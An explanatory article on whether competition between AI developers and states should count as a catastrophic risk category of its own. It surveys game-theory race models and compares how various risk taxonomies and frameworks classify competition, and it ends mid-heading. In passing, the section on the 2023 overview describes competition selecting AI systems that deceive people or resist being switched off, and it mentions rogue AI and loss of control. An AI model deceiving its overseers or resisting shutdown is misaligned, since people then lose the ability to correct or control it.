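# The AI race as a catastrophic risk category of its own

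## What an AI race is and why it was listed as a risk

An AI race is a competition between states or companies in which each feels it must develop or deploy artificial intelligence faster than it would if it had no rivals. The competitors may be armed forces that want faster weapons or companies that want to be first to market. Since 2023, several overviews of catastrophic AI risk have listed the race as a separate risk, alongside deliberate misuse, accidents inside organizations, and AI systems that people can no longer control.

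Whether to list the AI race separately matters in practice to anyone who draws up a risk assessment. Suppose the assessment already has rows for misuse, accidents and rogue AI. If a race does harm only by making those three more likely, adding a row for it counts the same deaths twice. If a race can end in catastrophe even when nobody misuses anything and every system works as designed, leaving out the row underestimates the risk. Someone who thinks the race only worsens other risks might still want the row, because regulators and diplomats can act on competition directly and a named row makes someone responsible for doing so.

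### Terms

Writers on AI risk use several key words loosely. A catastrophe here means harm to very large numbers of people, and some sources set a threshold, such as one million deaths.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk source | Something that can start a path to catastrophe by itself | A pan of oil on a lit stove |
| Amplifier (also risk factor or multiplier) | Something that makes other risk sources more likely or more severe | A dry summer, which lights no fires but helps each one spread |
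| Proximate cause | The last cause in the chain before the harm | The van driver who ran the red light, whatever made him late |
| Misuse | People deliberately using AI to cause harm | A swindler clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money |
| Misalignment | An AI system pursuing aims its developers and operators did not intend | A video app meant to please viewers learns to keep them up all night |
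| Organizational risk | Accidents that arise from how the bodies building or running AI work | A nurse gives the wrong dose because the day shift's note never reached the night shift |
| Structural risk | Harm that arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors and not from one actor's fault | A traffic jam in which every driver obeys the law |

A rogue AI is a misaligned system that people can no longer control.

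How directly a cause leads to harm is a poor guide to how much it matters. If a delivery firm sets impossible schedules, its drivers are still the proximate cause of their crashes, and the schedule amplifies the risk. But loosening the schedule might save more lives than any amount of driver training.

### Why careful competitors rush

An AI race is usually explained as a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party lead to a result that all of them dislike. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* illustrates it with two burglars whom the police question in separate cells. The burglars' payoffs are years in jail, but the same numbers can represent the losses of two AI companies that must each choose between careful testing and a rushed release. In each table cell, the first number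 is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. All the payoffs are losses, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| A rushes | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B is careful, A loses 1 by being careful and nothing by rushing. If B rushes, A loses 8 by being careful and 3 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and lose 3, though each would have lost only 1 if both had been careful. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

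The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Let *a* be the payoff when both companies are careful, *b* the payoff for a careful company whose rival rushes, *c* the payoff for a company that rushes while its rival is careful, and *d* the payoff when both rush. If *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If *a* > *d* as well, both companies end up worse off than if both had been careful. This can happen even if nobody is malicious or confused. The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Hendrycks makes this point about a model of two shopkeepers in a price war, which leaves out the customers, who gain from the war. In an AI race, the table leaves out most of the people a catastrophe would kill.

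Hendrycks changes the game by adding a punishment worth three years in jail for any burglar who confesses, which is equivalent to fining the companies 3 for rushing. A company that rushes past a careful rival now gets −3, which is worse than the −1 it would get if both were careful, so two careful companies have no reason to change. Two rushing companies have no reason to change either, because they get −6 each and one that slowed down alone would get −8. The fine therefore makes mutual care stable but does not guarantee it. This second game is called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but settle for rabbits if they doubt each other.

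Repetition can also discourage rushing, because a company that rushes today may face retaliation tomorrow. Hendrycks shows that this fails if both sides know which round is the last. Nothing deters rushing in the last round, so both sides will rush then regardless of what happened in the round before. The threat of retaliation therefore can't deter rushing in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first.

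Real AI development may not have this structure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) leaves open whether a race would produce a collective action problem, and how bad the problem would be. Market forces, regulation and liability all give companies reasons to sell safe products. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a sharper objection about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

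The essay's model is simple enough to work through. Let *W* be the value of winning with a system the winner can control, and suppose that losing to a rival costs the same amount. Let *D* be the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its system, and *q* the probability that this happens. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*,

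which is more than 0 only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above it the race is a Stag Hunt, and mutual restraint holds for as long as each side can be sure of the other. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own figures an agreement could be stable.

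That seems right, but it doesn't end the race. In the essay's model, a side that expects its rival to build still does better by building too, at any *q* short of certainty. Two governments that would both prefer to stop can therefore keep racing because they don't trust each other. The definition of an AI race at the start of this section covers that case, since it depends on what each competitor feels it must do. The model also assumes that whoever builds first determines the outcome for everyone. It is much less clear what *W*, *D* and *q* would refer to when a dozen firms are releasing slightly better products every few months.

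There is only a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose each round between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step along the track, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

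The researchers had planned to test whether a higher ceiling on the risk would make people more careful. Varying the ceiling between 60 and 90 per cent made no significant difference, and the players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their rival had done so. The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being ahead made a player less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 in the other).

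Every pair in the experiment was competing, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without a rival. The player who took the risk also suffered the setback, whereas the worry about AI is that everybody else would suffer it. The experiment does support the modest claim that one competitor's haste encourages another's.

### The 2023 overview

The best-known case for treating the AI race as its own category of risk is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, all then at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wrote it for a wide audience. The paper divides catastrophic AI risk into four "risk sources that warrant intervention" and gives each a kind of cause. For the kinds of cause, it cites Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which tries to classify the ways an AI system might become dangerous.

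| Category in the overview | Kind of cause in the overview | Yampolskiy's heading | What Yampolskiy put there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Intentional | On purpose | Military robots, sabotage, criminal software |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Environment | An AI extracted from an alien signal; a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | By mistake | Bugs, badly specified goals |
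| Rogue AIs | Internal | Independently | Systems that change as they improve themselves |

Unlike the other risk categories, the AI race does not match its counterpart in Yampolskiy's classification. Yampolskiy used "environment" as a heading for leftover causes related to a system's surroundings, and did not include competition between developers. Hendrycks and colleagues added the word "structural" to the heading and put competition under it. Reusing a heading is fine, but the citation does not support treating competition as a cause on the same level as an attacker's intention or a programmer's mistake. Support for that has to come from the race chapter itself.

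The chapter has three parts. The military part covers autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and handing command decisions to machines, and includes a story about a war that automated militaries start by accident. Its central argument is the payoff table in which one outcome is extinction. A general who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI weapon, but a 99 per cent chance of losing the war without it, may use the weapon. The corporate part covers rushed products and AI replacing workers, including AI researchers. The third part treats competition as a form of natural selection in which developers copy the AI systems that do best, and those may be systems that deceive people or are hard to switch off. It illustrates this with a story about an economy that humans no longer run.

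The paper's corporate section ends with the claim that failing to coordinate and stop AI races would be "the most likely cause ...", meaning one from which humanity could not recover. Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as their view, without giving a probability or comparing AI races with the other three risk categories. Hendrycks kept the sentence in his textbook two years later.

The paper's conclusion calls the four categories "four proximate causes", but that description doesn't fit the AI race well. A few paragraphs earlier, in a section on connections between the risks, the paper gives three examples in which the race leads to harm through the other categories. In the first, a corporate race leads a company to save money on information security, an AI system leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it, so the attacker is the proximate cause of any harm. In the second, a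 hurried research team mistakes progress in general capabilities for progress in safety, which leaves developers less time to learn how to control their systems, and one of the systems escapes control. In the third, an arms race produces stronger and more independent weapons, so a loss of control kills more people. The Center for AI Safety, in its own summary of the paper, likewise says that taking part in the race "ultimately amplifies global risk".

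To show that competition can be deadly, the corporate part of the race chapter cites three cases: the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to bring out in 25 months and which could catch fire when hit from behind; the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people; and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands. All three are accidents at companies under pressure, and a risk assessor would readily classify them as organizational risks. The chapter on organizations also shows that accidents can happen without a race. The space race had largely faded by the time the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, and the paper describes Chernobyl as a state project free of international competition. The race chapter has no comparable set of disasters that competition caused without an accident, an attacker or a faulty machine.

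The scheme would make sense under either of two readings. The first is that "proximate" may be the wrong word, and the four categories may be meant as the introduction describes them, as places where intervention is worthwhile. The claim about the most likely cause then becomes a claim about counterfactual contribution, the difference between total risk with the race and total risk without it. An amplifier can have a larger counterfactual contribution than any of the sources it acts on, so the claim could be true even if the race is never the last cause of a catastrophe. The second reading is that some paths in the chapter run from competition to catastrophe without misuse or misalignment. The obvious candidates are the accidental war and the slide into dependence on AI. The paper doesn't specify which reading is intended, and the choice affects the risk assessment because only the second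 reading justifies adding a new quantity of risk. Under the first, the race is a new label for risk that the other rows already contain.

### The earlier argument from structure

The idea that accidents and misuse don't cover every AI risk is older than the overview. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts sorted AI risks into those two categories. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, when the chain of causes is often much longer.

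Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways of 1914 as an illustration. According to a prominent account that historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause and widen the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that when explaining an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

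They then ask two questions, and their examples support different answers about whether an AI race needs its own row. One question is how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. If AI made it possible to track a country's missile submarines, that country might doubt its ability to answer a nuclear attack, and in a crisis it might escalate first. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems, so an assessment with rows only for misuse, accidents and rogue AI would have no row for it. But this is an example of structural risk in general, not specifically of an AI race. It requires rivalry between nuclear powers, and it could happen even if neither had developed AI faster than it wished.

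The other question is how the situation changes what people do with AI. An example is the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. This case, in which competitive pressure contributed to an ordinary accident, is much closer to an AI race in the sense used here.

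Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a rough test, by which a risk is structural if changing one actor's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. If one AI company became scrupulously careful and a less careful rival took its customers, the risk would be structural. If the company's caution removed most of the danger, the problem lay with that company. A structural risk can still end in an accident or an attack, which may be why they proposed a structural "perspective" to complement the accident and misuse perspectives, rather than a third category. Four years later, Hendrycks and colleagues listed competition as a risk category of its own.

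## Where risk lists since 2023 have placed competition

Few lists of AI risks give competition its own heading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the main headings of seven surveys of catastrophic or existential AI risk. Of these, only the 2023 overview has a heading for an AI race. The other six mostly use some mixture of misuse, misalignment, loss of control and a class called "systemic" or "structural".

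Chin finds the choice of categories in this literature "fairly subjective", but the placement of competition is more predictable, because it depends largely on the rule used to tell one risk from another. A race fits naturally in a list sorted by cause but not in one sorted by harm, because a race does not in itself injure anyone. A developer who sorts risks by what a developer can fix will probably leave it out. An assessor who borrows a list also adopts its rule, often without noticing.

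### A heading of its own

The 2023 overview classifies catastrophic risks by the kind of cause behind them, and Hendrycks's textbook keeps the race as a category. Competition has a strong claim to a category under that rule because it is almost purely a cause. But different kinds of causes can act together. A thief's intention and a company's haste can both contribute to the theft of an AI system, so the theft would fit two categories.

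A writer can list competition as a separate risk without expecting superintelligence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of superintelligence, but they too treat arms races separately from other risks.

### One row among 24

The largest attempt to pool existing lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database whose latest version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). The team first found 17,288 separate records through searches, citation trails and expert suggestions. Software trained on the reviewers' choices ranked the records most likely to be relevant first, so the team could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They later added 31 more from recommendations: 13 in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025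 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

Slattery and colleagues classify risks by who or what causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they arise before or after an AI system goes into use. They also classify risks by harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. "Competitive dynamics" is a subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harms, a domain that also covers inequality and the energy use of data centres.

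The team added this row because some of the risks they had collected did not fit the published classification they started from. For harms, that was a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and no place for competition. After a trial on 100 risks, the team added several rows, including "race dynamics and competitive pressure", which they later renamed.

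The MIT coders began with Yampolskiy's classification of causes. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same classification and put the AI race under its "environment" heading. The MIT coders found that they used that heading only when a risk had no actor behind it, and they eventually merged it into "other".

The definition of competitive dynamics fits awkwardly in a classification by harm. It describes developers or states rushing to build and use AI for advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe, error-prone systems. This combines a cause with an effect, and the effect is already covered by the row for systems that lack capability or robustness. A strict classification by harm would have left competition out. The next row, "Governance failure", has the same problem. The team seems to have kept both because they kept appearing in the documents, which is a fair reason to list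 competition but a poor one to treat it as a separate quantity of harm.

Sorting by harm also separates risks that the overview's race chapter groups together. Autonomous weapons go under cyberattacks and weapons, and organizations that hand decisions to AI to stay competitive go under loss of human agency. AI systems that escalate military tensions by competing with each other go under multi-agent risks, which is in a different domain. The coders assigned the risks in the whole overview to six subdomains, including competitive dynamics.

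Slattery and colleagues report that 21 per cent of the pooled documents treat competition as a risk, though only 1 per cent of the individual risks fall in that category. By comparison, 63 per cent of documents cover unfair discrimination, 60 per cent cover cyberattacks and weapons, 49 per cent cover AI that pursues its own goals, 27 per cent cover governance failure, and only 7 per cent cover multi-agent risks.

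The share of documents that mention competition must be higher than 21 per cent, because the coders put each risk only in the row that suited it best. A passage on an arms race in drones, for instance, could be counted only under weapons. The coders also recorded only what a document presented as a risk, so a remark that competition makes accidents more likely might not have been recorded. They did not mark a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika under competitive dynamics, even though the repository's own account of lost human agency cites it for the point that organizations may hand over control to stay competitive.

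The share has grown. FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* gives 12 per cent, the figure for the repository's first version in 2024. In the document-by-document coding, the row has a mark for 5 of the original 43 documents and for 9 of the 31 added later. (The total of 14 is one fewer than a figure of 21 per cent implies.) The increase may reflect who sent in suggestions rather than rising concern about an AI race, because the original documents came mostly from a systematic search and the later ones from recommendations. Some of the later additions are also older work, such as a 2022 survey by Clarke and Whittlestone, which is one of the nine marked. Of the last nine documents added, only Chin's has a mark in the row.

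The classification by cause is less informative about competition than it looks. The coders attributed 65 per cent of the risks in this row to human decisions, 10 per cent to AI systems and 25 per cent to neither clearly. They judged 40 per cent intentional and 45 per cent unintentional. These percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit a row of 20 entries. If so, the intentional and unintentional groups differ by one entry. The near-even split makes sense because a company in a race intends to go fast but not to cause a disaster, so a yes-or-no question about intent has no good answer.

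### A structural risk, set aside

Google DeepMind's researchers use a different rule. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how a developer might prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. They group risks by the kind of mitigation each needs:

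- misuse, where the user is the adversary;
- misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary;
- mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing it;
- structural risks, where incentives and culture drive the harm.

They add that these are not strict categories, since the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

By this rule an AI race belongs with the structural risks. No filter or training method removes it, and a company that dropped out would leave its rivals racing. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper because each tends to need its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions that a developer is badly placed to supply. They expect their technical work to help a little, because a regulator can demand more of AI systems once developers know how to train them towards any chosen target. Allan Dafoe, who with Zwetsloot had argued in 2019 that analysts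 paid too little attention to structure, is one of the paper's authors.

The paper also excludes mistakes, but for a different reason. The researchers think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, can make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. They make no such claim about structural risks. Although the paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, the researchers call structural risks "a much bigger category".

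The race is also missing from the paper's examples of structural risk, which include AI companions that crowd out human relationships, a gradual loss of human control, and dictatorships that AI makes permanent. Competition appears in two other places. Early on, the researchers call for shared standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". Later, in the part on mistakes, they name military use as one of two settings where a mistake could most plausibly do severe harm, because competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. The paper's definition would class the race as a structural risk, but both passages describe competition as making other risks worse.

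### An amplifier of every class

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, explicitly treats competition as an amplifier of risk. It sorts risks into three classes by who or what bears the main responsibility. People are mainly responsible for misuse, and the AI system itself for misalignment. In systemic risks, harm emerges from AI's place in larger social systems, and responsibility is spread thinly over many actors.

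Grey and Segerie place "race dynamics" outside their three classes of risk, first in a separate list of amplifiers that also includes accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. They hold that racing worsens all three classes, and they give it its own subsection. They argue that amplifiers deserve particular attention because they operate regardless of what a given AI system can do.

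But responsibility alone does not put the race outside the three classes. Many actors drive a race and none of them has to want the result, which is close to how the chapter describes a systemic risk. The two seem to differ in timing. The chapter's systemic risks, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, follow from AI that is already part of society, whereas much of a race takes place while companies are still building it. This distinction is reasonable, but assessors who adopt the scheme should know that it is a second rule, in addition to responsibility.

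The list of amplifiers is also rather mixed. It includes accidents, although an accident can start a catastrophe by itself and the 2023 overview treats accidents as a category of risk. It lists collective action problems separately from race dynamics, although a race is usually explained as a collective action problem. The list seems to consist partly of items that did not fit elsewhere. Its inclusion of race dynamics is therefore good evidence that Grey and Segerie think competition worsens other risks, but weaker evidence that they have ruled out competition as a separate path to catastrophe.

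### The first step towards a war

Chin places the AI race under geopolitical risk, a category named after what a race between countries might lead to. Chin also examines five other catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; and environmental damage.

Chin describes each of the six risks along seven dimensions instead of dividing them by a single rule. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the risk, how many agents it involves and whether its effects are linear. Geopolitical risk is the only one Chin calls second-order, meaning that its harm results from an earlier effect. In Chin's scenario, countries race to develop AI, the race raises tension between them, and almost any event could then set off a war. Chin compares this process with the Cold War, when rivalry between the United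 States and the Soviet Union made local wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense.

The risk in this account does not require an AI system to malfunction or anyone to misuse one. The countermeasures are mostly diplomatic, and Chin notes that they have less to do with how companies build and release AI. This placement covers only states, so it leaves out companies racing to market. The label "geopolitical risk" would also cover wars that began for reasons unrelated to AI, so an assessor who used it would need to say how much of the risk came from the race.

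The lists also differ on how much harm makes a catastrophe. Chin counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. A regional war that killed five million people could therefore qualify under Chin's definition but not under Grey and Segerie's, whatever its cause.

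### Lists with no row for it

Competition does not appear in risk lists based on what an AI model can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks. Chin lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code must work out how a systemic risk "stemming from a model" could come about. An AI race stems from the people and governments behind the models, so a developer could do this carefully without ever identifying a race as a risk.

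The developers' own safety frameworks are based on the same idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas on which its members broadly agree: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the company tests whether a model is capable of causing harm if misused and, if it is, adds security measures and limits on its use. Testing a model can show whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, but not whether its developer is in a race, because that depends on facts outside the model.

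In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, published a framework that the MIT AI Risk Repository summarizes as covering misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. Slattery and colleagues found nothing in it to enter under competitive dynamics, although a race could have fit under systemic risks. They did make an entry there for a 2024 framework from China's National Technical Committee 260, which sets cybersecurity standards. A standards body addresses a whole industry, so it has more reason than a single developer to list risks from competition between developers.

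This explanation fits the International AI Safety Report less well, because the report, which many governments support, is not limited to what one company can do. The 2025 edition groups risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Slattery and colleagues coded 11 subdomains of risk in that edition and 11 in the 2024 interim report, but did not code competitive dynamics in either. As with other documents in the repository, this means that the coders found no separate risk of that kind, though the report may still discuss competition.

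| Classification | What separates one risk from another | Where competition goes | Name used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2023 overview and Hendrycks's textbook | Kind of cause | One of four main categories | AI race |
| Slattery and colleagues | Kind of harm | One of 24 subdomains | Competitive dynamics |
| Shah and colleagues | Mitigation needed | Fits the structural class, which is out of scope | Race to the bottom, competitive pressure |
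| Grey and Segerie | Who or what is mainly responsible | Outside the three classes, as an amplifier | Race dynamics |
| Chin | Profile on seven dimensions | First step of the path under geopolitical risk | AI race |
| EU code of practice | What a model can do | Not one of the four named risks | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | What a model can do | No place in tests of a model | None |
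| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework | Misuse, loss of control, accident or systemic effect | No entry in the MIT coding | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic effect | No entry in the MIT coding | None |

### What each placement costs

When a company's risk list omits competition, nobody has to answer for it. A company might plan six weeks of safety tests and cut them to two because a rival has just released a new model. Its framework covers whether the model passed the tests, but may not cover why testing was cut short, so it would be nobody's job to object. This omission may be tolerable in one company's internal framework, since the company cannot end a race alone. It becomes a serious gap if a government adopts the company's list as a complete list of risks, because governments can act on competition in ways that companies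 can't.

Shah and colleagues put the race in a class of structural risks and then set that class aside. This has much the same result as leaving the race off the list, though naming the class at least lets readers see that something is missing. Shah and colleagues are open about the omission and give sensible reasons for it, but those reasons apply to developers. A ministry that borrowed the four areas would need to bring structural risks back into scope, since it can help create the new norms and institutions needed to address them.

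Giving competition its own top-level category makes it hard to overlook, but that category overlaps almost all the others. If a criminal kills people with a model stolen from a company that was rushing, an assessor using the overview's four categories could reasonably enter the deaths under the AI race, organizational risk or malicious use. Adding the three entries together would count the same deaths three times, and the overview offers no procedure for dividing them among the categories.

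Listing competition as one of 24 subdomains makes its overlap with the others less conspicuous but doesn't remove it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. The last omission matters most for competition, because its importance depends largely on how it affects the other risks. They also recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for companies reviewing a product's design. A design team can note under "competitive dynamics" that the company has rivals, but it has little power to do anything about them. That item would be more useful to the people who set the release date.

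Treating the race as an amplifier avoids the double count and suits most of what these authors write about competition, but a risk register can easily omit an amplifier. A typical register has a row for each risk, with a likelihood, a severity and the name of someone responsible. An amplifier has no severity of its own, so it tends to end up in the introduction, which is left out when somebody copies the table into a slide. An assessor can prevent this by listing amplifiers in a separate table and naming someone responsible for each, but there is still no row for deaths in the kind of war that Chin describes.

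## Tracing how competition raises the other risks

If competition amplifies the other risks, the same developers, with the same skills and machines, would be less likely to cause a disaster if they had no rivals. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to show why this might be true. The models generally show that rivals can make each other less careful, but their results differ on many other questions that matter for assessing the risk, including whether ten rivals are more dangerous than two and whether it helps if rivals can watch each other.

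### Two teams and one finish line

The usual starting point is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winning AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

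A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team drops to *s* = 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until they reach *s* = 0.5. They stop there because dropping to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

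The general rule comes from balancing a small gain against a small loss. Lowering *s* by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. The cost is ε times 1/*n*, the chance that the team would have won anyway and now wins with a less safe AI. The two balance at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

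Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for better-informed teams. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). When everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins with *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. In both cases *s* again stops at 1. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
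| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all make disaster more likely in this model. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to stay in contention, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The danger falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. For two fully hostile teams, doubling *µ* to 2 lowers the three figures in the top row to 0, 33 and 42 per cent.

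The model's payoffs are set up so that a team with no rivals would choose total safety, which means all the risk of disaster in the model comes from the race. A real company without competitors could still blunder, and the model doesn't estimate how often. The disaster in the model is a failed AI project, which an ordinary risk assessment would list under accidents or misalignment.

### How many rivals, and what they can see

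Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, every developer ends up with a product, and the least restrained product determines the chance of catastrophe for all of them. A single developer would be safer than any group of competitors. But as the group grows, loosening restraints a little is less likely to decide who wins, so developers are less tempted to do it. By Polborn's formula, two is the most dangerous number of rivals if winning is worth less to a developer than avoiding catastrophe. The most reckless developer's preferences set the level of restraint for everyone, because a more careful developer would reduce its own chance of winning without making anybody safer.

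A year later, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) built a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and crowding does increase the danger. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out will suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Extra money or computing power lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than that critical number, because some of it goes to safety, but raises the risk when there are more.

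An assessor therefore learns rather little from the number of competitors. It matters more whether newcomers bring their own resources or take a share of a fixed supply, and whether the danger comes only from the winner or from anyone who gets far enough. A crowded field can also be dangerous even if each competitor is cautious, because more projects can go wrong. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan finds this pattern in a model of competing AI labs. If each lab carries its own fixed hazard, labs may devote less to capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

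The result about information is also fragile, because learning that a rival has stopped may end a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. If the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, and each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, neither can count on that response, and both can end up racing until disaster strikes. Armstrong's teams set their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other, so learning how capable a rival is only tells them how much risk they need to take, which may make the race worse.

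Even that second kind of knowledge can backfire. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the firms only partly trust each other, slightly faster detection may tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

### Whether fear of disaster slows anyone down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers won't slow down even as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out when each decides when to deploy.

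In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a different answer because pausing reduces the danger in their model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. When the risk is low, racing at full speed is stable but lasting mutual restraint is not. In a middle range both are stable, as in a Stag Hunt, and when the risk is high only mutual restraint is. AI companies keep some of their capabilities private, and restraint is harder to sustain in the model if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

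The heads of the leading companies talk as though they were in the middle range. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei proposed slowing down, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, and critics have warned that government intervention could protect the leading firms. Still, the statements are hard to reconcile with the view that the size of the danger doesn't affect anyone's preferences.

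### When a safety advance makes a race more dangerous

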